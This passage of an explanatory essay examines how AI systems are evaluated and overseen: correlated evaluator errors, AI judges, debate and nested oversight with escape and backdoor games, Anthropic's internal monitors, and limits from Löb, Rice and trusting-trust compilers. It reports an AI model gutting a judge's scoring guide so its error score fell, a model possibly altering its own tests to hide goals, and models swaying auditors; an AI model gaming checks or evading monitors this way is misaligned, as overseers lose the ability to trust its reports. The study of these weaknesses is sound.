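Better models may not solve the problem. *Three Ceilings* (2026), which models markets for expert services, assumes that as AI models improve, their individual errors decline faster than the errors they share. The paper bases this assumption partly on the Goel and Kim studies, so Jo and colleagues' objection affects it too. If the assumption is right, average accuracy becomes a poor guide to a panel's safety. In the example with three evaluators, suppose each one's miss rate falls from 20 to 10 per cent, but only because it makes fewer individual errors. The chance that all three miss a flaw would fall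 only from 6.3 to 6.0 per cent.

### What institutions have in common

Organisations are harder to compare than models because they seldom test the same system in the same way at the same time. But outsiders can see some possible causes of shared errors.

Evaluators that use the same benchmark also inherit its mistakes. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) describes a question on which all four models tested chose D although the answer key listed B. The models may share a misconception, or the key may be wrong. If the key is wrong, every evaluator that uses it will mark a correct answer as an error. But bad answer keys do not seem to explain most shared errors. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), an audit flagged 5.5 per cent of the questions as possibly having wrong answers, but removing them changed the models' average error per question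 by only 5.3 per cent.

Separate evaluators can also share errors when they use the same testing software. The UK AI Security Institute publishes a testing framework called Inspect, which other researchers use to run and record their evaluations. Sharing it saves work and makes results easier to compare, but a scoring bug could affect the results of everyone who uses the same version.

The field also has few evaluators, and they often work together. METR has assessed models or research at both OpenAI and Anthropic, so a mistake in its methods could affect what the public believes about both companies. People from METR and Redwood Research worked together on the Hugging Face investigation and the later test of OpenAI's monitoring system. Close colleagues are probably more likely to try the same attacks and overlook the same ones. These evaluators also use AI models for some of their analysis,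 so they may share blind spots with the systems they examine.

Developers can share contractors too. In 2026, models from both Meta and Google reached outside companies during testing work with the same contractor, Irregular. The overlap alone doesn't show whether the contractor or either developer was responsible. But when one contractor works on tests for several developers, a weakness in its procedures could recur at each of them. A clean result at one of those developers is therefore weaker evidence about the procedures than a clean result from a separate contractor would be.

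### Choosing evaluators that differ

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) gives an exact criterion for when another monitor adds something: it must be able to tell apart two cases that all the existing monitors confuse. Suppose an agent's transcript looks the same whether or not the agent secretly sent a file to an outside server. Another model that reads the transcript cannot detect the transfer, but a simple program that records network traffic can. Because the criterion concerns what a monitor is able to distinguish, a second reader of the same transcript may still, in practice, notice something the first overlooked.

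The best panel therefore need not contain the best individual evaluators. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate of their 32 judges and replaced at most two. In all eight cases they tried, some replacement raised both their measure of diversity, by 25 to 56 per cent, and the panel's accuracy, by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The judges they removed ranked between first and sixth in accuracy, and the replacements between fifteenth and thirty-second. The gains came from removing strong judges that duplicated one another. Li and colleagues chose and compared the panels on the same items, so the improvement might be smaller on new material.

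This method needs questions with known answers, which are scarce for the most dangerous capabilities. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to predict shared errors from ordinary writing instead. They collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much more two models' responses shrank when compressed together than when compressed separately. A large difference suggests that the texts share patterns. They then corrected for patterns that remained after they scrambled the text's order.

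Models with less in common by this measure shared fewer errors on ten separate benchmarks. A score for shared errors beyond chance fell from 0.167 in the most similar fifth of model pairs to 0.086 in the least similar fifth. There was no such decline when pairs were sorted by similarity in meaning. The association was modest, with a rank correlation of −0.22 after controls. Tieman and Markou have not yet tested whether choosing dissimilar models makes a better panel.

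Organisations could measure shared errors most directly by planting faults in test systems. Several evaluators would examine the same systems without consulting each other, and the organiser would count the faults that all of them missed. If three evaluators each missed 20 of 100 planted faults, about one fault would be missed by all three if their errors were independent, and about six if 30 per cent of their misses had a shared cause. With only 20 planted faults and the same miss rate, the expected numbers would be 0.2 and 1.3, too close to tell apart reliably.

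Such an exercise would be expensive, because each evaluator would need the staff, computing power and secure access to test every system. Using different methods also makes results harder to compare, which is one reason evaluators adopt common benchmarks.

Diversity also creates more disagreements to settle. Suppose each of three evaluators wrongly objects to 10 per cent of safe systems, independently of the others. If one objection stops a release, the evaluators will block 27 per cent of safe systems. Requiring a majority reduces this to about 3 per cent, but the chance of approving a flawed system rises from 0.8 per cent to about 10 per cent, because two evaluators can now outvote the one that found the flaw.

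*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows that a majority vote can discard many correct answers. On 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one of 15 models answered correctly, but the majority was right on only 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent. Instead of relying on a vote, a regulator could run a further test for the alleged flaw even when only one evaluator objects. In the example, developers would face that extra test for about a quarter of their safe systems.

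## Using AI systems to check AI systems

In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents at a time were doing research and engineering work on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. They made more than a billion decisions that month, far too many for staff to read. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an automated monitor checks every action before it takes effect, and another system reviews the records afterwards. That second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of them reach a person. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* puts the flagged share at one or two transcripts per thousand, so people see roughly one transcript in one to two million.

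Developers also use AI judges to save money and time. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early account of the method, proposed AI judges because human ratings were expensive and no simple program could grade answers to open-ended questions. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) adds that human graders are too slow for the continuous evaluation developers may need during training. Developers use the verdicts as training rewards too, so a judge that scores answers higher for being long can produce a model that writes long answers.

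Some work is too difficult for the people available to check. A reviewer may not be able to tell whether a 60-page proof is correct, or may miss the one dangerous line in a large software change. Even when people can check the work, they may not keep up with the amount AI systems produce. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude wrote more of the code.

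A developer can test an AI judge by comparing its verdicts with people's, as long as people can tell which verdicts are right. If they can't, the developer might use another model to check the judge, but then needs a reason to trust that model too. Having people do the final review doesn't fully solve this. At Anthropic, automated systems choose the 50 transcripts that people see, so reading them can reveal false alarms but not serious cases the systems dismissed. Suppose the automated review wrongly dismisses one flagged transcript in a thousand, or about 100 a week. If staff also read 50 randomly chosen dismissed transcripts each week, they would have only a 5 per cent chance of finding one of these errors in a given week, but a 93 per cent chance over a year.

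### Three schemes that start with people

Three proposals from 2018 try to extend human judgement to work that people cannot judge directly. In recursive reward modelling, proposed by Jan Leike and colleagues, people first rate a model's behaviour on tasks they understand. A reward model learns to predict their ratings, and the developer trains the original model to earn high predicted ratings. Models trained this way then help people rate harder work. Someone judging an AI's design for a bridge might have one assistant check the load calculations and another the cost estimates. The scheme assumes that judging work is easier than producing it, and that people can rate the lowest-level tasks correctly without help. If people prefer confident reports to accurate ones on those tasks, the assistants will learn to write confident reports, and people will rely on those reports to rate all the harder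 work.

Iterated amplification, from Paul Christiano and colleagues, breaks questions into parts. A person who wants to know whether a drug trial supports its conclusion might ask copies of a model whether the researchers assigned patients at random and whether the averages match the data. The person combines the answers, and the developer trains a new model to give the combined answer directly. The person then uses copies of the new model to answer harder questions. The method assumes that people can divide hard questions sensibly and answer the smallest parts correctly on their own. Some questions may not divide well. For example, checking a report one sentence at a time can miss that the report as a whole is misleading, because every sentence may be accurate.

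In debate, a method proposed by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human judge picks the winner. If one claims that a 5,000-line program is safe, the other can point to a line that it says leaks passwords. They then argue about that line, so the judge doesn't have to read the other 4,999. The judge must still be able to settle this smaller dispute correctly. Debate also assumes that a false claim is harder to defend than a true one. This assumption could fail if the debaters cooperate to deceive the judge, or if one answer is easier to argue for whether or not it is true.

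### How many steps to take

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how well a weaker model can oversee a stronger one. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent from deceiving it or escaping. They rated the players with Elo scores, the system that chess uses. If the opponent is *d* points ahead in a game, the overseer's chance of winning is

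1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)).

An overseer whose Elo rating in a game is 400 points below its opponent's wins about one game in 11. As a rough measure of general ability, the researchers used a separate Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They fitted a curve to show how skill at each game changed with general ability, and used these curves to estimate how often oversight would succeed if the opponent's general rating was 400 points higher than the overseer's.

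| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | As a group of five villagers, find the secret player who is eliminating them | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right answer after two debaters argue for opposite ones | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program that still passes its ordinary tests | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company over five simulated months | 9.4% |

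Debate looks best, but a judge guessing at random would be right 50 per cent of the time. More encouragingly, more capable judges did better in the main debate test, while more capable debaters were no better at winning. In Backdoor Code, general ability helped the attackers more than the inspectors because stronger models more often wrote backdoors that worked. Their working backdoors were no more likely to escape notice than those of weaker models.

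If overseeing a much stronger model in one step usually fails, several smaller steps might work better. In nested scalable oversight, a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which is then trusted to check the next. Every step has to succeed, because a model that fooled its overseer would then oversee the next model.

A simplified case based on Engels and colleagues' equations shows how splitting oversight into steps can raise its chance of success. Suppose the strongest model is 800 points above the first overseer in general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill at the game. Suppose also that the overseer's role in the game gives it a 400-point advantage over an equally able opponent. In a single step, this advantage cancels half of the gap, so the overseer is still 400 points behind and wins 9 per cent of the time. With two steps, each gap is 400 points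 and the advantage cancels all of it. Each step then succeeds 50 per cent of the time, and both succeed 25 per cent of the time.

| Steps | Ability gap at each step | Overseer's position in the game | Success at each step | All steps succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 400 behind | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 400 | Level | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 | 200 ahead | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 100 | 300 ahead | 85% | 27% |

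Splitting oversight into steps helps at first because each overseer faces an opponent closer to its own ability. But however small the gap becomes, the overseer can never be more than 400 points ahead, so no step succeeds more than about 91 per cent of the time. Each extra step also adds a chance to fail. Four steps work best here, but the process as a whole still fails two times in three.

Whether splitting oversight into more steps helps depends heavily on how much the game favours the overseer. With no such advantage, one step succeeds about 1 per cent of the time and two steps 0.8 per cent, so splitting lowers the chance of success. With an 800-point advantage, the best series of steps succeeds 88 per cent of the time. But if a developer had to repeat this for every new generation of models, the chance of no failures would drop below half by the sixth generation.

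Engels and colleagues reached similar conclusions across many settings. More steps helped as the ability gap grew if the game favoured the overseer, but a single step was best if it favoured the opponent. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, the best number of steps rose with the gap. In Backdoor Code, two steps were best for medium gaps and one for larger gaps.

These results are calculated, because Engels and colleagues ran only single steps with real models. They also prompted the models to deceive instead of training them to. They assumed the steps were independent, but noted that dependencies between steps could make errors worse or better. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the success rates may not apply to current models.

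### How many human labels a judge can save

All these schemes ultimately depend on correct human judgements, and experts' time is expensive. Suppose an evaluator wants to know what share of a model's answers is safe. Experts label a few hundred answers, and an AI judge labels a hundred thousand. The evaluator compares the judge's labels with the experts' on the answers both labelled, to estimate and correct for the judge's bias.

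Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on how many expert labels this correction can save. If the judge is no more accurate at judging than the model is at its own task, an evaluator can save at most half of the expert labels, even with unlimited labels from the judge. The theorem assumes yes-or-no labels on randomly chosen answers and a judge that is right at least half the time, and it applies to every unbiased correction method that uses only the labels as data.

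The saving depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's labels and the experts'. Using the judge is equivalent to multiplying the number of expert labels by at most

1 / (1 − ρ²).

Dorner and colleagues showed that ρ² cannot exceed ½ when the judge is no more accurate than the model, so this factor cannot exceed 2.

Even a judge that seems good may fall well short of that limit. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 900 of them safe. The judge wrongly flags 90 of the safe answers and catches 70 of the 100 unsafe ones, so it is right 88 per cent of the time. Without correction, it would rate the model 84 per cent safe instead of 90. Fewer than half of the 160 answers it flags are unsafe, and ρ² is only about 0.24. An evaluator who needed 1,000 expert labels without the judge would still need about 760 with it. The judge is wrong slightly more often than the model, so measuring the judge's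 mistakes takes nearly as much expert work as measuring the model's.

The theorem is about estimating a rate, but the same judge can be much more useful for finding individual faults. An expert who read only the 160 flagged answers would find 70 of the 100 unsafe ones.

Uncorrected judges can also rank models in the wrong order. If a judge marks yes-or-no questions against its own answers, and every model is right wherever the judge is right, then a model disagrees with the judge only when it corrects a mistake. The best model corrects the most mistakes, so it gets the lowest mark. Dorner and colleagues proved that the ranking is completely reversed under these conditions. They also calculated that, without further assumptions, a judge might need to be right more than 99 per cent of the time to rank leading models reliably, because those models often differ by only a few percentage points.

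In their experiments, a yes-or-no judge saved at most half of the labels, and often far fewer, except when leading models judged a much weaker one. A judge can save more when judging is much easier than the task, or when developers have enough data to train a specialised judge. For example, a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could save up to three-quarters of the labels. The limit is therefore tightest for a new model that is better than any available judge.

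Comparing two models is harder still. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a correction may not work equally well for both, so a judge that is accurate on the old model may be wrong about the new one. Yet according to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most existing evaluation systems either treat the judge's output as true or use rough fixes such as combining several prompts.

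### AI judges in use

Besides disagreeing with experts, an LLM judge can give different answers to the same question. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) estimated how often a judge would prefer each of two options if asked repeatedly. On 43 per cent of the pairs, its chance of choosing either one was between 20 and 80 per cent. An evaluator who asked only once would not see this uncertainty.

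*VIVA LA VIDA* (Xu, Zheng and Han, October 2026) described a system in which AI models tried to solve an open mathematical problem and other models checked their work. The problem is to find the largest share of a two-way conversation that an adversary can erase while the message still gets through. The answer is unknown, and the proofs were in ordinary mathematical prose that no proof-checking program could verify, so three judges, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all had to approve each claimed solution.

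The judges reviewed 12 attempts and never approved one unanimously. In 10 of the 12 cases, even a correct proof could not have been approved. Claude had returned either an error or a response that the software could not read, and the software recorded this as a vote against approval. The lack of approvals could be mistaken for caution, since the records looked just like those of a unanimous rejection, and nothing alerted the researchers during the runs.

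Gemini approved three attempts that GPT rejected. A system with Gemini as its only judge would have announced three solutions to the problem. Gemini had also written 10 of the 12 attempts, so it must have written at least one of the three it approved. No expert reviewed the three disputed attempts, and Xu and colleagues could not tell whether asking Gemini twice would have worked as well as adding another model. The rates come from 12 attempts at one problem, so they are weak evidence about other systems, but they do show that a record of "not approved" can hide a faulty judge.

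The system also saved useful results in a library for later attempts. Of the 93 results added, 24 came from judges' reviews of rejected proofs. One of these was a judge's correction of faulty arithmetic, which the system stored as if it were an established fact about the problem. About 12 per cent of the library's answers to later queries cited at least one result from these reviews. Xu and colleagues did not test whether this harmed any later proof.

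Judges can also fail when a developer uses their scores to improve a system automatically. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes one AI model rewriting the instructions of another that graded software from 1 to 5. The first model replaced the whole scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge then returned text with no scores, and a 3 was filled in automatically for every quality. The reference scores happened to average close to 3, so the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, and the system kept the placeholder.

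Wahi recommends treating an AI judge as an adviser that cannot overrule mechanical checks, such as whether the output contains the required scores. Such checks would have rejected the empty guide, but not a well-formatted guide with a subtle mistake. Wahi's own system still uses an AI judge to decide whether changes make sense. Engineers also provided reference scores for only 15 of the 54 software projects, and a model tuned to match them scored the other 39. The evidence comes from one author's experience with one family of models.

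The model under review may also persuade the auditor. *Who Audits the Auditors?*, a blog experiment, set up 150 cases in which an AI model defended a decision that lacked the evidence required by the relevant policy. An AI auditor gave a first verdict, in most cases read a reply from the model, and then gave a final verdict. In 12 per cent of cases, the auditor began with doubts but ended by approving the decision, although the reply added no new evidence. A reminder to stay independent reduced this to 4 per cent.

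None of the 25 cases without a reply ended in a wrongful approval, but this is a small comparison group. If the true rate were 12 per cent, 25 cases would still include no wrongful approvals about 4 per cent of the time. As one remedy, the post proposes letting an auditor withdraw an objection only if it receives the missing evidence or explains why it no longer needs that evidence. But a strict rule would make it harder for an auditor to rightly change its mind after hearing a better argument about the same facts.

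### Models that help to assess themselves

In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic said its staff had used the model extensively to debug the software that tested it, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. The company acknowledged that a misaligned model, one with goals its developers did not intend, could influence the software meant to measure its abilities. Staff in a hurry might also accept code changes they did not fully understand.

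Anthropic did not consider this a significant risk with Opus 4.6. It thought its current training was unlikely to produce a model with dangerous and coherent misaligned goals, and it had found no evidence of such goals in this one. The second reason is weaker than it sounds, because the company might also have found no evidence if the model had altered the tests to hide its goals. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a post on LessWrong, objects that Anthropic acknowledged this circularity without resolving it. The first reason does not depend on these particular tests, but readers cannot check it.

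Anthropic said it was monitoring the risk and developing ways to reduce it, but it did not describe those methods in the card's discussion of the problem. Its wider process included human review. Specialist teams wrote a report on the model's dangerous capabilities, a separate internal team criticised it, and the company consulted outside experts before its chief executive and another senior official decided which safeguards to require. These reviewers could catch a bad argument in the report, but to catch a scoring program that the model had quietly changed, someone would need to inspect the changes or rerun some tests on a copy of the software that the model had never touched.

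Anthropic also had some evidence that did not depend on this software. Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the scores at which Anthropic could no longer use scores alone to rule out that the model could automate the company's research. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on staff members' impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher or engineer. But some thought it could with powerful enough supporting software, and all 16 worked for the company that wanted to release the model.

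In September 2026, Anthropic used its own models to measure how much of its research and development they were doing, based on internal records that included Slack messages. Its R&D Automation Index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI is not involved, to AL5, where it works without people. At AL3, AI collaborates closely with people. At AL4, it "leads" by completing most of a task from general instructions while a person supervises. The models rated 26 per cent of the work at AL4 in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, and more than 90 per cent at AL3 or higher.

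The models might overestimate AI's contribution because employees mention Claude often, or underestimate it because the records leave out work that agents did without discussion. If the same model rated both months' records with the same instructions, a constant bias would not easily explain the rise from less than 1 to 26 per cent, but it could still make the 26 per cent figure too high or too low.

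Business Today reports that Anthropic acknowledged the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. The company's monitors blocked about one in 47,000 of its agents' decisions in August. Blocking decisions may limit harmful actions, but it does not test whether the index is accurate. The METR researchers embedded at Anthropic would be better placed to test the index. If they rated 400 randomly chosen tasks themselves, they could estimate the share of tasks led by AI to within about four percentage points, without using the models' ratings.

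## What logic and computability say about verifying a verifier

If METR's researchers rated Anthropic's tasks themselves, a sceptic could still ask who checks METR. Since the 1930s, logicians and computer scientists have studied exact versions of this question, such as which programs can check other programs and whether a system of proof can establish its own reliability. They proved that some kinds of checking are impossible in general. But a particular system may still be checkable even if no method works for every system, and people often overlook this difference when they argue about AI.

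### Two limits on general methods

No tool can correctly determine, for every program, whether it would ever print a company's master password. For any program X, one can write a new program that runs X silently and then prints the password. The new program prints the password if and only if X eventually finishes, so a tool that was always right about the password could be used to determine whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that for every program.

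Henry Gordon Rice generalised the result in 1953. His theorem concerns properties that depend only on what a program does. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has the property. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as its length.

Many individual programs are still easy to judge. A program that adds two numbers and cannot read the password file will not print the password. A tool could approve programs like this one, return "don't know" for the rest and never be wrong. Rice's theorem implies only that the tool would fail to approve some harmless programs.

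Kurt Gödel proved a related limit in 1931 for formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules so exact that a computer can check every step of a proof. His second incompleteness theorem applies to any formal system that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a computer can list. If such a system is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction such as 0 = 1, it cannot prove its own consistency. Even if it could, the proof would be weak evidence, because an inconsistent system can prove everything, including that it is consistent. An evaluator's approval is similarly weak evidence of safety if the evaluator approves safe and dangerous models equally often.

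Here too, the limit is on general guarantees. Most mathematics rests on ZFC, an infinite list of axioms. ZFC cannot prove that the whole list is consistent, but *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) notes that ZFC can prove the consistency of any finite set of axioms from the list. Every proof uses only finitely many axioms, so ZFC can prove that the axioms behind any one proof are consistent.

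### Why a system cannot trust its equals

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* also gives a precise meaning to trust between formal systems. One system trusts another about a statement *p* if it can prove "if the other system proves *p*, then *p* is true". Martin Löb showed in 1955 how little a system can trust itself in this sense. With □*p* standing for "this system can prove *p*", his theorem is

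□(□p → p) → □p.

In words, if the system can prove that a proof of *p* would make *p* true, then it can already prove *p*. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) illustrates this with the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture. If the standard axioms of arithmetic could prove the seemingly harmless claim that the hypothesis is true if it is provable, they could also prove the hypothesis itself, even if it were false.

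Löb's proof uses a sentence L, defined as "if L is provable, then *p*". Gödel had shown how to construct sentences like this, which refer to their own provability. Suppose the system can prove "if *p* is provable, then *p*".

1. If the system had a proof of L, it could also prove that L is provable. Combining this with L would give a proof of *p*.
2. The system can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves "if L is provable, then *p* is provable".
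3. By the starting assumption, it also proves "if *p* is provable, then *p*". It therefore proves "if L is provable, then *p*".
4. That sentence is L, so the system has now proved L, and can prove that L is provable.
5. *p* follows from these two facts.

A general rule of self-trust would supply the starting assumption for every statement, including 0 = 1, so the system would prove 0 = 1. The same would happen if the system trusted a separate copy with the same axioms, because both copies prove the same statements.

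Two different systems cannot fully trust each other either. Suppose A trusts everything B proves, and B trusts everything A proves. B can then prove that A is consistent, since a system whose theorems are all true never proves a contradiction. A can prove that B proves this, and because A trusts B, A can prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, A must then be inconsistent.

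A system can prove that a weaker one is sound, though, meaning that everything the weaker one proves is true. If T₀ is ordinary arithmetic, T₁ can be T₀ with added axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true. T₂ adds the same kind of axioms about T₁, and so on. Each system can prove that those below it are sound, but cannot prove this about itself or those above it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied this to self-improving AI in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). They considered an agent that acts only when it can prove that the action serves its goal. To build a successor that works the same way, the agent has to prove that the successor's actions will serve the goal too. The simplest argument is that the successor will have proved this before acting, and that whatever it proves is true. But by Löb's theorem, the agent can't prove the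 second claim if the successor uses the same formal system. It would have to give the successor a weaker system, so an agent that started with T₅ could approve only five generations of successors.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle but thought these only partly solved the underlying problem. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) builds on a further result that lets certain proof-based agents approve successors like themselves, provided they can prove some convenient facts about their environment. The difficulty also arises outside arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once agents can reason about sentences that refer to their own beliefs, and proposes two replacements that avoid this.

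### Trust without proof

Formal proof is all or nothing, but people usually trust one another by degrees. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that Löb's obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. It also sketches conditions under which agents that maximise expected benefit would keep their properties over time.

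*Logical Induction* (2016) gives a detailed example of probabilistic self-trust. It describes a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted, and for revising them with more computing time. The method treats its future revisions as justified. Even if it currently gives a statement a low probability, the probability it gives that statement on the condition that its own later estimate is above 95 per cent is at least 95 per cent.

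The method avoids paradox because this trust is slightly imprecise. An example is the sentence "the later estimate for this sentence will be below 50 per cent". If the later estimate is exactly 50 per cent, the sentence is false, so the method assigns it a very low probability given that estimate. Given only that the later estimate is extremely close to 50 per cent, the method assigns it roughly 50 per cent. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) describes this as limited-precision access to later beliefs.

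These guarantees are approximate and improve as the method runs for longer. They also cover only the method's reliance on its own future estimates, so they give METR no reason to trust any other evaluator. But they show that Löb's theorem is a poor argument against trusting an equally capable evaluator. A regulator can reasonably be 95 per cent confident in an evaluator as capable as its own staff, if the evaluator has a good enough record.

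### A supervisor for every supervisor

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that using one AI to supervise another leads to an endless regress. Gumbau Mezquita defines an AGI as a system that can in principle run any computation and can rewrite itself, treats safety as a property of the system's behaviour on every possible input, and looks for an algorithm that could certify safety without error.

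The preprint first applies Rice's theorem to self-modification. Under some technical conditions, no algorithm can determine for every system whether its next change to itself will preserve its safety. Gumbau Mezquita then argues that a supervisor able to check everything an AGI does must also be an AGI. The same result would apply to that supervisor, to its own supervisor and so on, so any finite series would end with a system that nobody has certified.

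The result about self-modification gives a formal reason not to rely on a March test of a model that the company trained further in April. No general method can guarantee in advance that all such changes will be harmless, so somebody has to check the model again after each one. The preprint describes a regime in which the system pauses after every change until it passes a new check.

The regress argument is weaker because it applies a result about a class of systems to a single supervisor. Undecidability means that no single procedure answers a question correctly for every member of an infinite class. Rice's theorem doesn't show that any particular program is impossible to check, and people have checked some important ones. In 2009, for example, an Australian team completed a computer-checked proof that the code of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, meets its specification.

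The argument also assumes that every supervisor keeps rewriting itself. A developer could freeze the supervisor instead, and Gumbau Mezquita accepts that an algorithm may be able to certify that a system will stay safe once its behaviour has stopped changing. Rice's theorem would still rule out a method for checking every possible frozen supervisor, but the developer needs to check only one.

Another step assumes that a checker can inspect only a limited number of a system's responses. This is true if the checker can only ask questions, but not if it can also reason about the code. A million tests of a program that doubles whole numbers would leave infinitely many inputs untested, whereas a short proof can cover them all. Nobody has a comparable proof for a large language model, but that is due to current methods and models and does not follow from the theorem.

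Gumbau Mezquita also acknowledges that exhaustive search could in principle settle the question for any fixed, finite system. This is of little practical use for large systems, since even 300 bits of memory can be in about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. In the preprint's conclusion, Gumbau Mezquita concedes that whether a particular system's changes will escape its checks is an empirical question. A regulator should therefore not wait for a universal safety checker, but it could still find good evidence about a particular system.

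### What an evaluator cannot see

Mahran reaches a similar regress by starting from the limits of perception. He groups together the cases an evaluator cannot tell apart, then assumes that the evaluator's response depends only on a case's group and that the evaluator remembers nothing from one case to the next.

In Mahran's example, a judge marks worked solutions in mathematics but reads only the final answer. The answer is a digit from 0 to 9 and the reasoning is either valid or flawed, so there are 20 possible solutions, but the judge can distinguish only the ten answers. It must give the same response to a valid and a flawed solution that both have the answer 7, whether it is marking them or describing its own abilities. It cannot discover this blind spot by looking at the solutions one at a time.

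Someone who reads the reasoning could point out the blind spot, but they have blind spots too. Certifying all of an evaluator's limits would take a more capable evaluator, whose own limits would also need certifying. Mahran concludes that the regress "has no privileged end point".

This conclusion is about an evaluator's overall limits. A particular assessment usually requires much less, because the evaluator only has to distinguish safe from unsafe systems in the respect being tested. A teacher can test whether the judge notices a certain kind of error by inserting one into a valid solution and submitting both versions. Because she inserted the error herself, she doesn't need a third party to confirm which version is flawed.

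A judge that saw no difference between the two versions might still guess correctly. Mahran calculates that if its guesses are independent, its chance of getting both versions right is at most one in four. Over ten rounds, its chance of getting every version right is below one in a million. Mahran's limit applies only to cases presented separately, so a judge that saw the two versions side by side might discover the blind spot itself.

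The teacher's test doesn't cover errors she did not think of. Testing every pair of the 20 solutions would take 190 comparisons, but no one could test every pair of possible programs. Mahran acknowledges this, and also that real perception is noisier than the theory assumes. The theory gives good reason to doubt any claim that an evaluator has no blind spots, but not to dismiss evidence that it can detect a specific fault.

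### When the tools are untrusted

An inspector who understands a program's code may still miss a problem introduced by the software that built it. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, described such a case in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. It involves a compiler, the program that translates code written by people into instructions a computer can run. Programmers usually build a new version of a compiler with an older one.

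Thompson described a compiler that secretly added a backdoor whenever it compiled the program that checks users' passwords. When it compiled a new compiler, it gave that compiler the same hidden behaviour. Whoever set this up could then remove every trace from the source code. Someone could read the source code of the password program and the compiler line by line and find nothing wrong, yet every new compiler built this way would still add the backdoor. Checking the older compiler's source code would not help either, because the compiler that built it might have had the same problem.

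In the 2000s, David A. Wheeler developed a reply called diverse double-compiling, which uses an independent compiler. Suppose the suspect compiler is said to be the result of translating its own source code. An inspector first translates that source code with the independent compiler. This produces a new compiler that will probably contain different instructions from the suspect one but should behave the same way. The inspector then uses the new compiler to translate the source code again. If translation always gives the same output for the same input, the second result should match the suspect compiler exactly.

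A match shows that the suspect compiler corresponds to its source code, so an inspector can judge the compiler by reading that code. A mismatch is a reason to investigate, though it could have a harmless cause. Wheeler demonstrated the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC.

The independent compiler can have flaws, as long as it translates this source code correctly and doesn't contain the same hidden trick. The inspector therefore needs reason to believe that the same person did not tamper with both compilers, but doesn't need to trace the history of every earlier compiler.

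The method would be hard to apply to AI training. Repeating the training would be extremely expensive, and small differences in the order of calculations usually produce a slightly different model, so a mismatch would reveal little. But the same idea could help check the software that tests models. For example, after Claude Opus 4.6 helped debug Anthropic's test software, another team could have scored the same answers with its own independently written program and compared the results.

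### Checking the output instead of the producer

Often an answer can be checked without verifying whoever produced it. If a stranger claims that 8,051 is the product of 83 and 97, anyone can check by multiplying the two numbers, whether the stranger is a mathematician, an AI model or a liar.

A proof checker extends this to much harder claims. Software such as Lean lets people and AI models write proofs in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel accepts or rejects each step. Checking a proof this way is mechanical, even though finding it may take great ability. Unlike stacked AI judges that read one another's text, the checker receives everything it needs to determine whether the proof is valid.

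The theorems above do not prevent this, because the checker examines each proof and so doesn't need a rule that everything the producer proves is true. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) makes a similar suggestion for an agent that wants to build another. Because it is difficult to approve every judgement the new agent might make, the first agent could forbid it to act and use it only to prove theorems. Rice's theorem is not an obstacle either, since the checker can reject any program that comes without a proof.

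But it will reject some safe programs. Gumbau Mezquita discusses proof-carrying code, which in this setting would require an AI to attach a proof of safety before it acts. Checking the proof stays fast, but the AI cannot take a safe action whose proof would be too complex. Cryptographic proofs about computation also let people check a result without trusting whoever produced it.

A person who accepts a checked proof still has to trust several things.

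| What the person trusts | What could go wrong | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The checker | A bug lets it accept an invalid step | A small kernel, and a second checker by different programmers |
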